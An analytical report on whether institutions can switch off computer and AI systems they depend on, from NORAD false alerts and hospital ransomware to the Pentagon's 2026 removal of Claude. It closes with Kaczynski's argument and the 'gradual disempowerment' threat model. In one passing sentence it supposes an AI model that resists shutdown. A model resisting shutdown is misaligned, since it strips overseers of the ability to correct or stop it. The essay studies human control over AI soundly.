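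By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also quotes an account by Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, in which a telephone call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned from a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, although their timing fits the next major false alert, which began at 2.26 a.m., just as well.

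*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes a false alert on 3 June 1980. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers, showed two missiles and then, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But when the command's staff telephoned NORAD, it had no sign of an attack.

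NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to test the lines. It had the same form as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what their computers were sending. When they ran the system in the same configuration three days later to find the fault, they set off another false alert.

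The officers had three reasons to reject the warning of 3 June. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. They could check the first point because the satellites and a radar system called Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD.

This is good evidence that people can overrule a computer when they have another source of information. Brown praised a design that lets human judgement "override computer mistakes", and that design meets the standard Buchanan drew from Weizenbaum's book. But the other source was also a network of machines, and officers could not have checked for missiles by eye. Hart and Goldwater accept this, writing that the United States was dependent on its computers for the task but "not controlled by them".

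Their account also suggests that if NORAD's computers had shut down, the other three command posts would still have had data from the satellites and Pave Paws. They would have lost data from the radars that tracked missiles launched from the Soviet Union, because those radars reported only to NORAD. That would have made it harder to tell a real attack from a false signal.

The officers also had regular practice. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences about doubtful signals, or about four a day, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who seldom had to take over, these officers had to judge the computers' output all the time. This practice may be the best protection in any of the cases here, but it came from the system's faults and ambiguities, so the officers would get less of it if engineers made the sensors more reliable.

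Officials and critics disagree about how dangerous the alerts were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alerts had in no way brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. But the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and it told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the result could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if relations had been more tense.

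Sagan's argument is persuasive because the officers relied on the absence of any other signal. If the satellites' displays had shown a real missile test, the officers would have needed longer to be sure, and they had only minutes. Hart and Goldwater raise the opposite danger, that officers busy tracing a false warning might be slow to recognise a genuine attack.

To put things right, NORAD built a separate $16 million centre for testing software, so that nobody would have to run tests on the live system. It also changed the form of the test message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out.

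### Repairs and medical care by hand

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The crashes affected airlines, hospitals and banks, among others. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but many of the crashed machines could not receive a fix over the internet, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

How quickly an organisation recovers then depends on how many technicians it has. Suppose it has 10,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes. The work will take 125 hours, or almost 16 eight-hour days. An organisation that had cut its support staff because its computers rarely failed together would be among the last to recover. Sensible managers would repair the most important computers first, so the worst of the disruption could end long before the last repair.

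Hospitals provide the clearest examples of people going back to paper. In a ransomware attack, criminals make an organisation's data unreadable and demand payment to restore it. Doctors and nurses may lose access to patients' records, test results and drug lists all at once. They write orders by hand and carry them around the building, and the hospital may send ambulances elsewhere.

In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota studied how cyberattacks on hospitals affect patients. They used records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, to compare attacked hospitals with others before and after each attack. Patients who arrive after an attack begins may be unusual, because those who can go elsewhere often do. The researchers therefore paid particular attention to patients who were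 already in hospital, and found that these patients' risk of dying there rose.

This is strong evidence that a sudden return to paper can kill people, but the size of the effect is uncertain because fairly few patients were in hospital when an attack began. Medicare records contain little information about younger patients. They also don't show whether people died because a nurse lacked a drug record, a test result came late or the staff were overwhelmed. Comparing attacked hospitals with others will also miss some of the harm if diverted patients crowd the other hospitals.

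The attacked hospitals generally stayed open, which we would not expect from Darrach's picture of complete breakdown. But the study also shows that an attack can do a lot of harm even when a hospital stays open. Horgan and colleagues found that popular accounts of the Irish bank strikes also overlooked harm in this way.

### Did any of this amount to breakdown?

None of these outages brought down a society or came close, except possibly the false alerts at NORAD, which risked war. The outages count against a strong reading of Darrach's claim, that losing its computers would quickly ruin an industry. The Bank of New York was still in business sixteen years after its record loan, and U.S. airlines were flying again the same evening or the next day.

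It counts much less against his actual claim, which was about losing all the computers. In most of these cases, people fell back on somebody else's computers. The New York Fed had working systems when the Bank of New York did not, Amazon's customers moved to other data centres, and callers could reach the British police because the telephone network was running. In a general outage, these fallbacks would fail together. Only the taxi in New York and the hospitals' paper charts might have kept working, and the taxi only until it ran out of petrol.

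The outages of November 2026 provide a little evidence about what happens when several systems fail at once. Kerravala counted six major outages in six days, apparently unrelated, and Microsoft, Workday and the FAA all had trouble on the 13th. The United States coped without much difficulty, but email, personnel software and air travel don't depend on one another very closely. Losing electricity, telephones and payments on the same day would be much harder to handle, since people use each of them to repair the other two.

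How long the outage lasts matters as much. A central bank loan can get a bank through a day, as a ban on take-offs can for an airline and paper records can for a hospital. After a month, the loan would be supporting a bank that still couldn't do its job, the airlines would have had no income, and the nurses would be exhausted, though they might also have become better at working on paper. The outage caused by the Korean fire lasted long enough to test this for some public services, but the rest of the country's computers kept working.

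| Outage | Cause | What went wrong | Main fallback | Length and recovery | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data in the live system | False warning of a mass attack | Officers checking other sensors | Under 6 minutes | Ten fighters launched; $16 million test centre |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty chip | False warnings on 3 and 6 June | Officers checking other sensors | Minutes each time | Bomber crews alerted twice |
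| Bank of New York, 1985 | Software failure | Bank could not pass on bonds | Central bank loan | About a day | Interest on $22.6 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | Windows computers crashed worldwide | Repairs by hand | Hours to days | Cancelled flights, closed offices |
| South Korea, 2025 | Fire | Hundreds of public services stopped | Offices and other computers | Weeks or longer | Civil servants' files |
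| Microsoft, 2026 | Hidden defect under heavy load | Email and other services | Telephones, waiting | 24 hours, then 12 more to finish recovery | No reliable total |
| FAA, 2026 | Network upgrade | Take-offs across the United States | Aircraft stayed on the ground | 5 hours; delays into the next day | Up to 12,462 cancelled flights |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2026 | Software bug | Logins and transfers | Cash, other banks | Much of a day | No reliable total |
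| Hospitals under ransomware attack | Crime | Records, orders and test results | Paper, other hospitals | Often weeks | Higher risk of death for patients already there |

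## Can a government or an industry remove a system on purpose?

Several governments have deliberately removed computer systems that many people used. They had time to prepare, and the work usually carried on, but in most cases another computer system took over the work. The clearest examples of a return to manual work come from elections.

### Back to the red pencil

In 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used machines from one manufacturer, Nedap. That October, a campaign group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers showed that someone with a few minutes' access to a machine could replace its software. At the end of the month, the government withdrew its approval of about 1,200 machines from another manufacturer, Sdu, because eavesdroppers could pick up their radio signals and learn how people were voting. Amsterdam and the other municipalities that had planned to use them had about three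 weeks to borrow other machines or go back to paper before a parliamentary election, which took place on time.

The Dutch government considered another computerised voting system before it settled on paper. In September 2007 an advisory commission recommended using one machine to print each vote and another to count the printouts. The cabinet decided in May 2008 that it could not make the printers secure enough against eavesdropping, so it chose paper ballots and red pencils. The whole country voted this way in the European election of June 2009. The municipalities lost the use of machines they had paid for, and counting took longer.

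Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 3 March 2009 that using Nedap voting machines in the 2005 federal election had been unconstitutional. It held that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. The court let the 2005 result stand and did not rule out machines that voters could check, but at the next federal election, less than seven months later, everyone voted on paper. This changed little for most Germans, because only about two million had used the machines in 2005.

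Ireland abandoned its electronic voting machines before it came to depend on them. It bought about 7,500 and tried some out in 2002, but cancelled their national introduction in 2004 after an independent commission would not vouch for their accuracy and secrecy. The government gave up on the machines in 2009 and sold them for scrap in 2012, at about €9 each. The project had cost roughly €55 million, including several years of storage. The case shows that a government can write off a large investment, though Ireland took eight years from cancelling the introduction to scrapping the machines.

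Voting is unusually easy to return to paper because elections are rare and the number of ballots is limited. About 9.8 million people voted in the Dutch election of 2006, at roughly 10,000 polling stations, or about 1,000 ballots per station. At ten seconds per ballot, counting them all three times would take one person a little over eight hours, or a team of five less than two hours. Dutch ballot papers are very large, so a real count takes longer. Election staff can work late to finish it, whereas a bank that falls behind on Monday has new payments to process on Tuesday.

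Paper voting had also survived in Germany. Most of the country had never stopped using it, so the printers, rules and volunteers were still in place. Counting votes also requires few past records. Unlike a bank clerk, who needs yesterday's balances to start work, vote counters don't need the ballots from the last election. They do need the list of voters, which the authorities kept on computers. Dutch municipalities also continued to use software to add up the results from their polling stations, so even this return to paper was only partial.

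Officials could also argue that paper was better. The German judges cared more about whether voters could check the count than about its speed. A bank that returned to ledgers would have trouble offering its customers a similar benefit.

### Fourteen years after the warning

The United States is replacing telephone equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which it considers a security risk. The House intelligence committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it "because it was affordable and it worked", as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee wrote in a joint report on Chinese AI.

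In 2020 Congress created a programme to pay for the removal. It first provided $1.9 billion, but carriers needed about $4.98 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could cover only about 40 per cent of their approved costs. Carriers normally had a year from their first payment to finish, with possible extensions, but some couldn't afford the work and left the old equipment running while they waited. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

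The FCC then raised the money by auctioning rights to use radio frequencies. The auction brought in about $3.5 billion (Stan, 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B*), and the FCC had repaid the loan by September (Krishnan, 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*). Phone companies paid for the frequencies, but the removal still cost the public money because the government could have spent the proceeds on something else.

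Carriers also have to dispose of the equipment and prove it. A company serving Utah paid $11,000 to settle an FCC probe after it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The small sum suggests the FCC saw this as poor record-keeping rather than a serious threat.

Carriers could not have gone back to manual operation, because nobody can connect a mobile call by hand. They needed replacement equipment, and several companies outside China made suitable products. Money and politics caused most of the delay. The lesson for other industries is that a ban does little if the users are poor and nobody pays for the alternative.

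### Changing the software on 30,000 desks

The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein chose to remove a supplier although no emergency forced it to. In April 2024 its government decided to move about 30,000 workplaces from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free alternative, as a step towards dropping other Microsoft products. It wanted more control over its data and systems and less dependence on one foreign company. In 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to other email software in about six months. By the end of that year, nearly 80 per cent of workplaces outside the tax offices had switched to LibreOffice.

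The state government expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, against a one-off investment of €9 million in 2026. At that rate the investment would pay for itself in about seven months, compared with ten years in the earlier example of an institution stuck with an old system. But the figures come from the government promoting the change, and they leave out the time staff spend learning new programs and dealing with files that don't open properly.

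Many of the remaining workplaces use specialist programs built to work with Word or Excel, and the state has to change those programs before it can remove Office. The pensions office had the same problem, because hospitals had come to rely on its address list. An average completion rate of 80 per cent can therefore make the remaining work look easier than it is.

A replacement may also not last. Munich's city government spent roughly a decade moving about 15,000 computers to Linux, a free operating system, and finished in 2013. Four years later the council voted to go back to Windows. The city could remove Microsoft's software from its own computers, but staff still had to exchange files with people who used it.

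### A tax file from the 1960s

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects American federal taxes, keeps its main record of individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File. Programmers wrote the first version in the early 1960s, partly in assembly language, which is specific to one kind of computer. The IRS has spent most of the time since then trying to replace it.

An IRS plan from the 1970s for a more powerful system ended in 1978, after members of Congress worried that it would threaten taxpayers' privacy. A second programme had cost more than $3 billion by the late 1990s without producing the integrated system the IRS wanted. A third, the Customer Account Data Engine, handled some of the simpler returns from 2004, but the IRS stopped extending it to the harder ones and started on a successor. By 2023 the agency was aiming to finish around 2030.

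None of these plans involved going back to clerks. The IRS has had trouble even with replacing the system, which is the easier kind of disconnection. One reason is that it can't stop using the file for long. The IRS handles well over 100 million individual returns a year, most of them within a few months, and Congress keeps changing the rules. Engineers therefore have to copy the system while it is in use and changing, and the copy must produce the same results for people whose accounts contain decades of adjustments. When the results differ, someone has to work out whether the new program or the old one is wrong.

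The IRS is also an example of how an old system can survive by being adequate. In any single year, keeping the file is safer than replacing it, and an official who delays the change is unlikely to be blamed. When the IRS's systems failed on the filing deadline in April 2018, the fault was in fairly new storage equipment rather than the old program, and the IRS gave taxpayers another day. The repeated failures to replace the file therefore show that money and a deadline are not enough, but they don't prove that replacement is impossible.

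### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Defense Department removed an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, that it was using in a war. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

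The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the government, which would disconnect Claude. Alternatively, he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, so that Anthropic could not withdraw it.

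On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months. Anthropic was one of the few AI companies the Pentagon allowed to work in classified settings (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). On 5 March the department told its organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September.

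Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This advice would have been more useful before the order. It is unclear how much the agencies' work suffered. Most were probably using Claude as a general assistant, for tasks such as writing memos, which staff had done themselves a year earlier and could do again.

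The military kept using Claude after the order, including in operations against Iran, according to a CBS News report cited in Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026). McNamee cites *Washington Post* sources who said Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to analyse classified data and help the military choose and rank targets. The military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. This was consistent with the six-month period, so "Despite Federal Ban" is a little misleading. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting the move away from the Anthropic tools used in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

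Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models". The harder work was taking apart each connection between Claude and the department's other software, and getting security approval for whatever replaced it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Users also had to learn the new models' faults, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. This is a smaller version of the problem Bainbridge described in factories, where people have to take over without a feel for how the system is behaving.

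By 10 September, the department had moved about 90 per cent of its work, according to Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his claim that military users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had also written the memo that justified the ban, so he had a reason to present the replacements favourably. *미 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report that the department stopped using Anthropic's products in early October. It had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude.

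The removal took a little over seven months, instead of the six allowed. This was quick by the standards of the IRS, but slow for a tool that Kahn described as more like a chatbot on top of existing software. The department had been using Claude for less than two years, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The department also controlled the timing, because Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. A supplier that could cut off access could have turned the planned withdrawal into a sudden outage.

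The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. On 27 August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. But the judge said the department was free to choose its supplier, so the ruling did not require it to start using Claude again. Hegseth had also used a second law, and on 25 September another court upheld his decision under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

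The wider government's break with Anthropic was less complete. In April the company announced Mythos, a powerful new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. The California ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it around that time, less than two months after the president said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. This suggests that an order to remove a supplier is harder to keep when the supplier has something the government wants.

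### Models that companies may not know they have

Chinese AI models could be harder for American companies to remove than Claude was for the Pentagon. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report that examined companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that had adopted such models because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine how they behave and run the models independently.

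*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report as warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees' chairmen use those figures in their foreword, but for foreign technology in general, with Huawei and ZTE as their main example. They write that replacing AI models that others have adapted and passed on "can take months of work".

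Both estimates may be right. One company could need months to replace a model it knows about, while the whole economy could need years because some companies don't know which models they are running. A developer can download a Chinese model, modify it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. An inspector can find a Huawei radio by climbing a mast, but has no equivalent way to spot a renamed model inside a chatbot. The committees therefore put one group of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

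The comparison with Huawei is weaker on cost. The billions covered new hardware and the labor to install it, whereas a company can download a replacement model and would mainly pay to test and adapt it. It is also unclear why taxpayers should pay for Airbnb to switch models.

Open-weight models reduce one risk of dependence, because the developer cannot switch off a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Sweden's vulnerability committee had feared that a foreign embargo would leave the country without spare parts, but a model doesn't wear out. The House committees point to other risks of dependence. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, users could keep the models they had, but these would gradually fall behind newer ones.

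The planned removals compare as follows:

| System | Who decided | Time allowed | Time taken | Cost | Completed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting machines | Government | Three weeks for the Sdu machines | Under three years in all | Machines written off | Yes, by reversion |
| German voting machines | Constitutional Court | Until the next election | Under seven months | Machines written off | Yes, by reversion |
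| Irish voting machines | Government | No deadline | Eight years, including disposal | About €55 million | Yes, before national use |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Congress and the FCC | A year per carrier, plus extensions | More than six years since the programme began | About $5 billion | Hard to confirm for every carrier |
| Microsoft Office in Schleswig-Holstein | State government | In stages | About 20 months for most desks | €9 million in 2026 | Partly, by replacement |
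| Individual Master File | IRS | Several missed targets | Decades | Over $3 billion on one failed programme | No |
| Claude at the Defense Department | President and defence secretary | Six months | Just over seven months | No known total | Yes, by replacement |

### Cutting off everyone else

A government can also disconnect a system that its citizens depend on while keeping its own access. On 8 January 2026, during large protests, Iran's government cut off almost all of the country's connections to the global internet, and it began to restore them only after about three weeks. The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated that the shutdown cost more than $37 million a day, which would come to nearly $800 million over 21 days. The estimate is rough because NetBlocks bases it on the size of the economy and how much of it is online, rather than on a count of lost sales.

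Iran could do this because it had spent years building a fallback. Its National Information Network links banks, government offices and approved websites inside the country, and many of them can work without international connections. The domestic network was also disrupted during the shutdown, but the authorities could restore parts of it while keeping foreign sites blocked. State media and selected officials kept their international access.

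The Taliban government in Afghanistan had much less to fall back on when it cut off the country's internet on 29 September 2025. Mobile telephone services largely stopped too, along with banking and many flights. The government restored the connection after about two days. The disruption may have changed its mind, since its own offices also needed telephones, but it never fully explained either decision.

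These shutdowns show that a state can impose a very damaging disconnection on people who have no say in it, but not that a state could give up computers itself. Iran's government relied on its domestic network throughout, and used computers to decide whose connections to block. Kling had expected databases to be hard to reverse because the people who would gain from switching them off do not control them. In Iran, the government controlled the shutdown, and other people suffered most of the harm.

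### Has any military given up a system that its rival kept?

Minsky argued in *Life* that if the United States switched off a computer it depended on for defence, the Russians would have it at their mercy. The history of SAGE, the air defence system, is consistent with this but doesn't test it. The air force closed many SAGE centres in the 1960s and 1970s, as missiles replaced bombers as the main danger. The last one closed in 1983, after newer computers had taken over the remaining work. The backup system, added in the 1960s in case the main centres were destroyed, was also a network of computers, smaller ones at radar stations. Nobody in authority seems to have proposed going back to plotting aircraft by hand.

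The two rivals' systems may also not have been entirely separate in SAGE's last years. SAGE's computers used vacuum tubes, which American manufacturers had largely stopped making. By some accounts, the air force had to buy replacements from countries in the Soviet bloc.

A better test is Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Its computers had to track warheads and guide interceptors to them within minutes, which no human organisation could have done. The only site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, after the United States had spent about $6 billion on the programme. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the army shut most of it down early in 1976. The Soviet Union kept its own missile defences around Moscow.

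The US military gave up a major computing capability, Safeguard, while its main rival kept one, and this did not leave the country at the rival's mercy. But the United States did not depend on Safeguard. A treaty limited each side to 100 interceptors at one site, far too few to stop a full attack, and the Americans relied mainly on the threat of retaliation. They also kept one of Safeguard's large radars and its computers running to warn of an attack.

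Safeguard refutes a broad version of the rivalry argument, that no country can ever risk being the first to switch off a military computer. It does not refute Minsky's own version, which was about a system that the country's defence ran on. Actual cases may never refute that version, because governments choose to give up systems they can spare, and the examples are therefore unlikely to include the ones they depend on most.

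The treaty probably mattered too. It kept each side from building a defence that covered its whole territory, so although it did not make both sides switch off, the Americans knew roughly how large an advantage they were conceding. Without that limit, the House might have been less willing to close a site that had only just opened.

The Defense Department removed Claude during a war, although Minsky's comparison with the food supply might suggest that it could not. But it did so gradually and never planned to fight without such a model. It also had several other suppliers, whereas Minsky imagined a single computer running a country's defence. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, whichever company made the model, because it might have fallen behind its competitors and left American forces with inferior tools. Concern about falling behind was therefore a reason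 to change suppliers, but it also made a return to working without such models very unlikely.

The same concern influenced the courts. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the ban on Anthropic, saying it did not want judges managing how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The department had used this technology for about two years. Its analysts could presumably have gone back to reading the reports themselves, though more slowly, but neither side proposed this.

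Rivalry can also be a reason to disconnect. The US Navy revived celestial navigation partly because it feared that an enemy might interfere with its computers. In July 2013, soon after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance, a Russian newspaper reported that the Federal Guard Service, which protects the country's leaders, was buying 20 electric typewriters for 486,000 roubles, then about $15,000. Nobody can read a typed page over a network, but the service used typewriters only for a few sensitive documents and kept its computers for everything else.

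## Does dependence on AI change the answer?

The computers that most worried Minsky in 1970 did not exist yet. He and Darrach had in mind machines that would run economies and plan wars, while the computers that banks depended on sorted cheques. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a little of the work Darrach predicted. For example, the US military has used one to help choose and rank targets. But no government has put one in charge of its economy. Albania came closest in name in September 2025, when its prime minister made an AI program called Diella the minister for public procurement, though he kept legal responsibility for it. People can come to depend on a model that never resists shutdown, so a model that does resist would be a separate problem.

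### How far do institutions rely on AI?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November 2026, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

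These figures measure use, which is a poor guide to dependence. An employee who has a chatbot tidy up her emails is a daily user, but she could go back to tidying them herself tomorrow. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff may use AI no more often than she does, yet be unable to settle a claim without it. Profits are not a reliable guide either. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. Many of the others could probably stop using it with little disruption, but a company that had replaced its staff with equally expensive software would also report no effect.

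AI has gone furthest in programming. Claude writes roughly 90 per cent of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, and describes one proposed change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Rosenberg thought large systems became incomprehensible because so many people worked on them, but now even a small team can fail to understand its own program because a model wrote most of the code. If Anthropic lost Claude, its programmers could still learn how the code works by reading it, as new employees do with unfamiliar programs, but they would have no experienced colleague to ask.

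Google DeepMind's AI also writes most of its production code. But about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and said that humans remained involved as AI automated some components. These findings are reassuring about oversight, but they are weaker evidence that programmers could take over if the AI were disconnected. Steering a change might mean rewriting half of it or typing a sentence of instructions, and a programmer who only types instructions for five years may lose the skill to write code unaided, like Bainbridge's plant operators, whose manual skills declined through disuse.

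*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. OpenAI says humans are "still central" to the work, though some of its researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. If an engineer cost $1,500 a day, that would pay for about fifteen engineers, who would probably get less done and do different work.

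We can roughly estimate how much an AI company would slow down if it gave up its own AI tools. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found the company was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without it, Anthropic would slow to about 1.2, which is 40 per cent slower than now but still faster than before.

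This assumes that the staff have kept their skills, and the estimate behind it is uncertain, since the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, a 40 per cent slowdown would not stop the company from working. It might ruin the company if competitors kept their AI, which is a commercial version of Minsky's argument about the Russians.

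### Kaczynski's argument and the replies to Joy

Theodore Kaczynski argued in his manifesto, which the Washington Post printed in 1995, that people might depend on intelligent machines too heavily to switch them off. Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. His argument reached many computer scientists when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, quoted it in "Why the future doesn't need us", an essay in the April 2000 issue of Wired. Joy had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before he knew who wrote it. He was horrified by Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in the reasoning.

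Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on machines, without deliberately handing over power and without the machines seizing it. As society's problems became more complex and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more decisions because the results would be better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running would be too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines would then be in effective control, and "turning them off would amount to suicide".

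Kaczynski's argument, unlike Minsky's, does not depend on a foreign rival or a machine that gets out of hand. Its weak point is the step from machines making better decisions to people being unable to make them at all. If a ministry switched off the model that sets its budget, its budgets would get worse. That would be suicide only if its officials had also lost the skill to budget, or if the economy had grown so complicated that an ordinary human budget would wreck it. Both could happen, but probably not in every institution at once. Kaczynski also writes about "the machines" as if people had to keep or lose all of them together.

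He allowed for another outcome, in which humans keep control of the machines. The average person might then control a car or a home computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. People could still disconnect those systems, but most would have no say in the decision, as Iranians had none in January 2026.

The quotation may have attracted more attention than Joy wanted. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on it, although Joy's main concern was with technologies that could copy themselves and cause destruction. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research, and many of the replies addressed that proposal. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, expected humanity to muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes". It matters a good deal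 here whether such a catastrophe would include a long failure of the machines people relied on, but the forecast hardly engages with Kaczynski's reasoning.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid gave a more useful answer. They accused Joy of looking at technology in isolation, when societies push back against technologies and reshape them. Their examples included nuclear power and genetically modified food, which had both seemed unstoppable until the public objected. The later history of nuclear power supports them. In 2000, when nuclear power supplied nearly a third of Germany's electricity, the government agreed with the power companies to phase it out, and the last reactors closed in 2023. But Germany replaced the reactors with other sources of electricity, and nobody asked Germans to use much less of it. The phase-out is therefore evidence that a society can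 replace one source of electricity, which is easier than doing without electricity.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, replied later in 2000 that he doubted machines would soon be clever enough to take over, because software remained brittle and badly made even as computers got faster. AI has since advanced much further than this argument suggested. Even in 2000, though, bad software didn't prevent dependence. Weizenbaum had described bad operating systems in 1972 that people couldn't get rid of.

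### Why nobody decides to hand over control

Kaczynski explained the drift mostly by convenience. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a fuller mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on people to keep running. If AI can do what people now do, more cheaply or better, that dependence weakens.

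A company that needs workers has to pay them enough to stay. Once AI can do their jobs, competition pushes the company to use it, even if the managers would rather keep their staff. As wages make up less of total income, ordinary people have less to spend, and businesses have more reason to make what other businesses and the owners of AI want to buy.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. About five-sixths of US federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes, much of it on wages. A government that collected most of its money from AI companies, and used AI for its paperwork and policing, would lose less by neglecting its citizens. It would also have less to fear from them, because it would rely less on officials and police officers who can refuse an order they find outrageous.

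Culture could change in a similar way. People have always had to write, perform or at least repeat an idea for it to spread. If AI systems produce most of the articles, songs and conversation, and choose what each person sees, ideas can spread even if they don't serve the people who live by them. The three changes reinforce one another. Rich AI companies can pay for lobbying and persuasion, and a government that depends on their taxes is less likely to restrain them.

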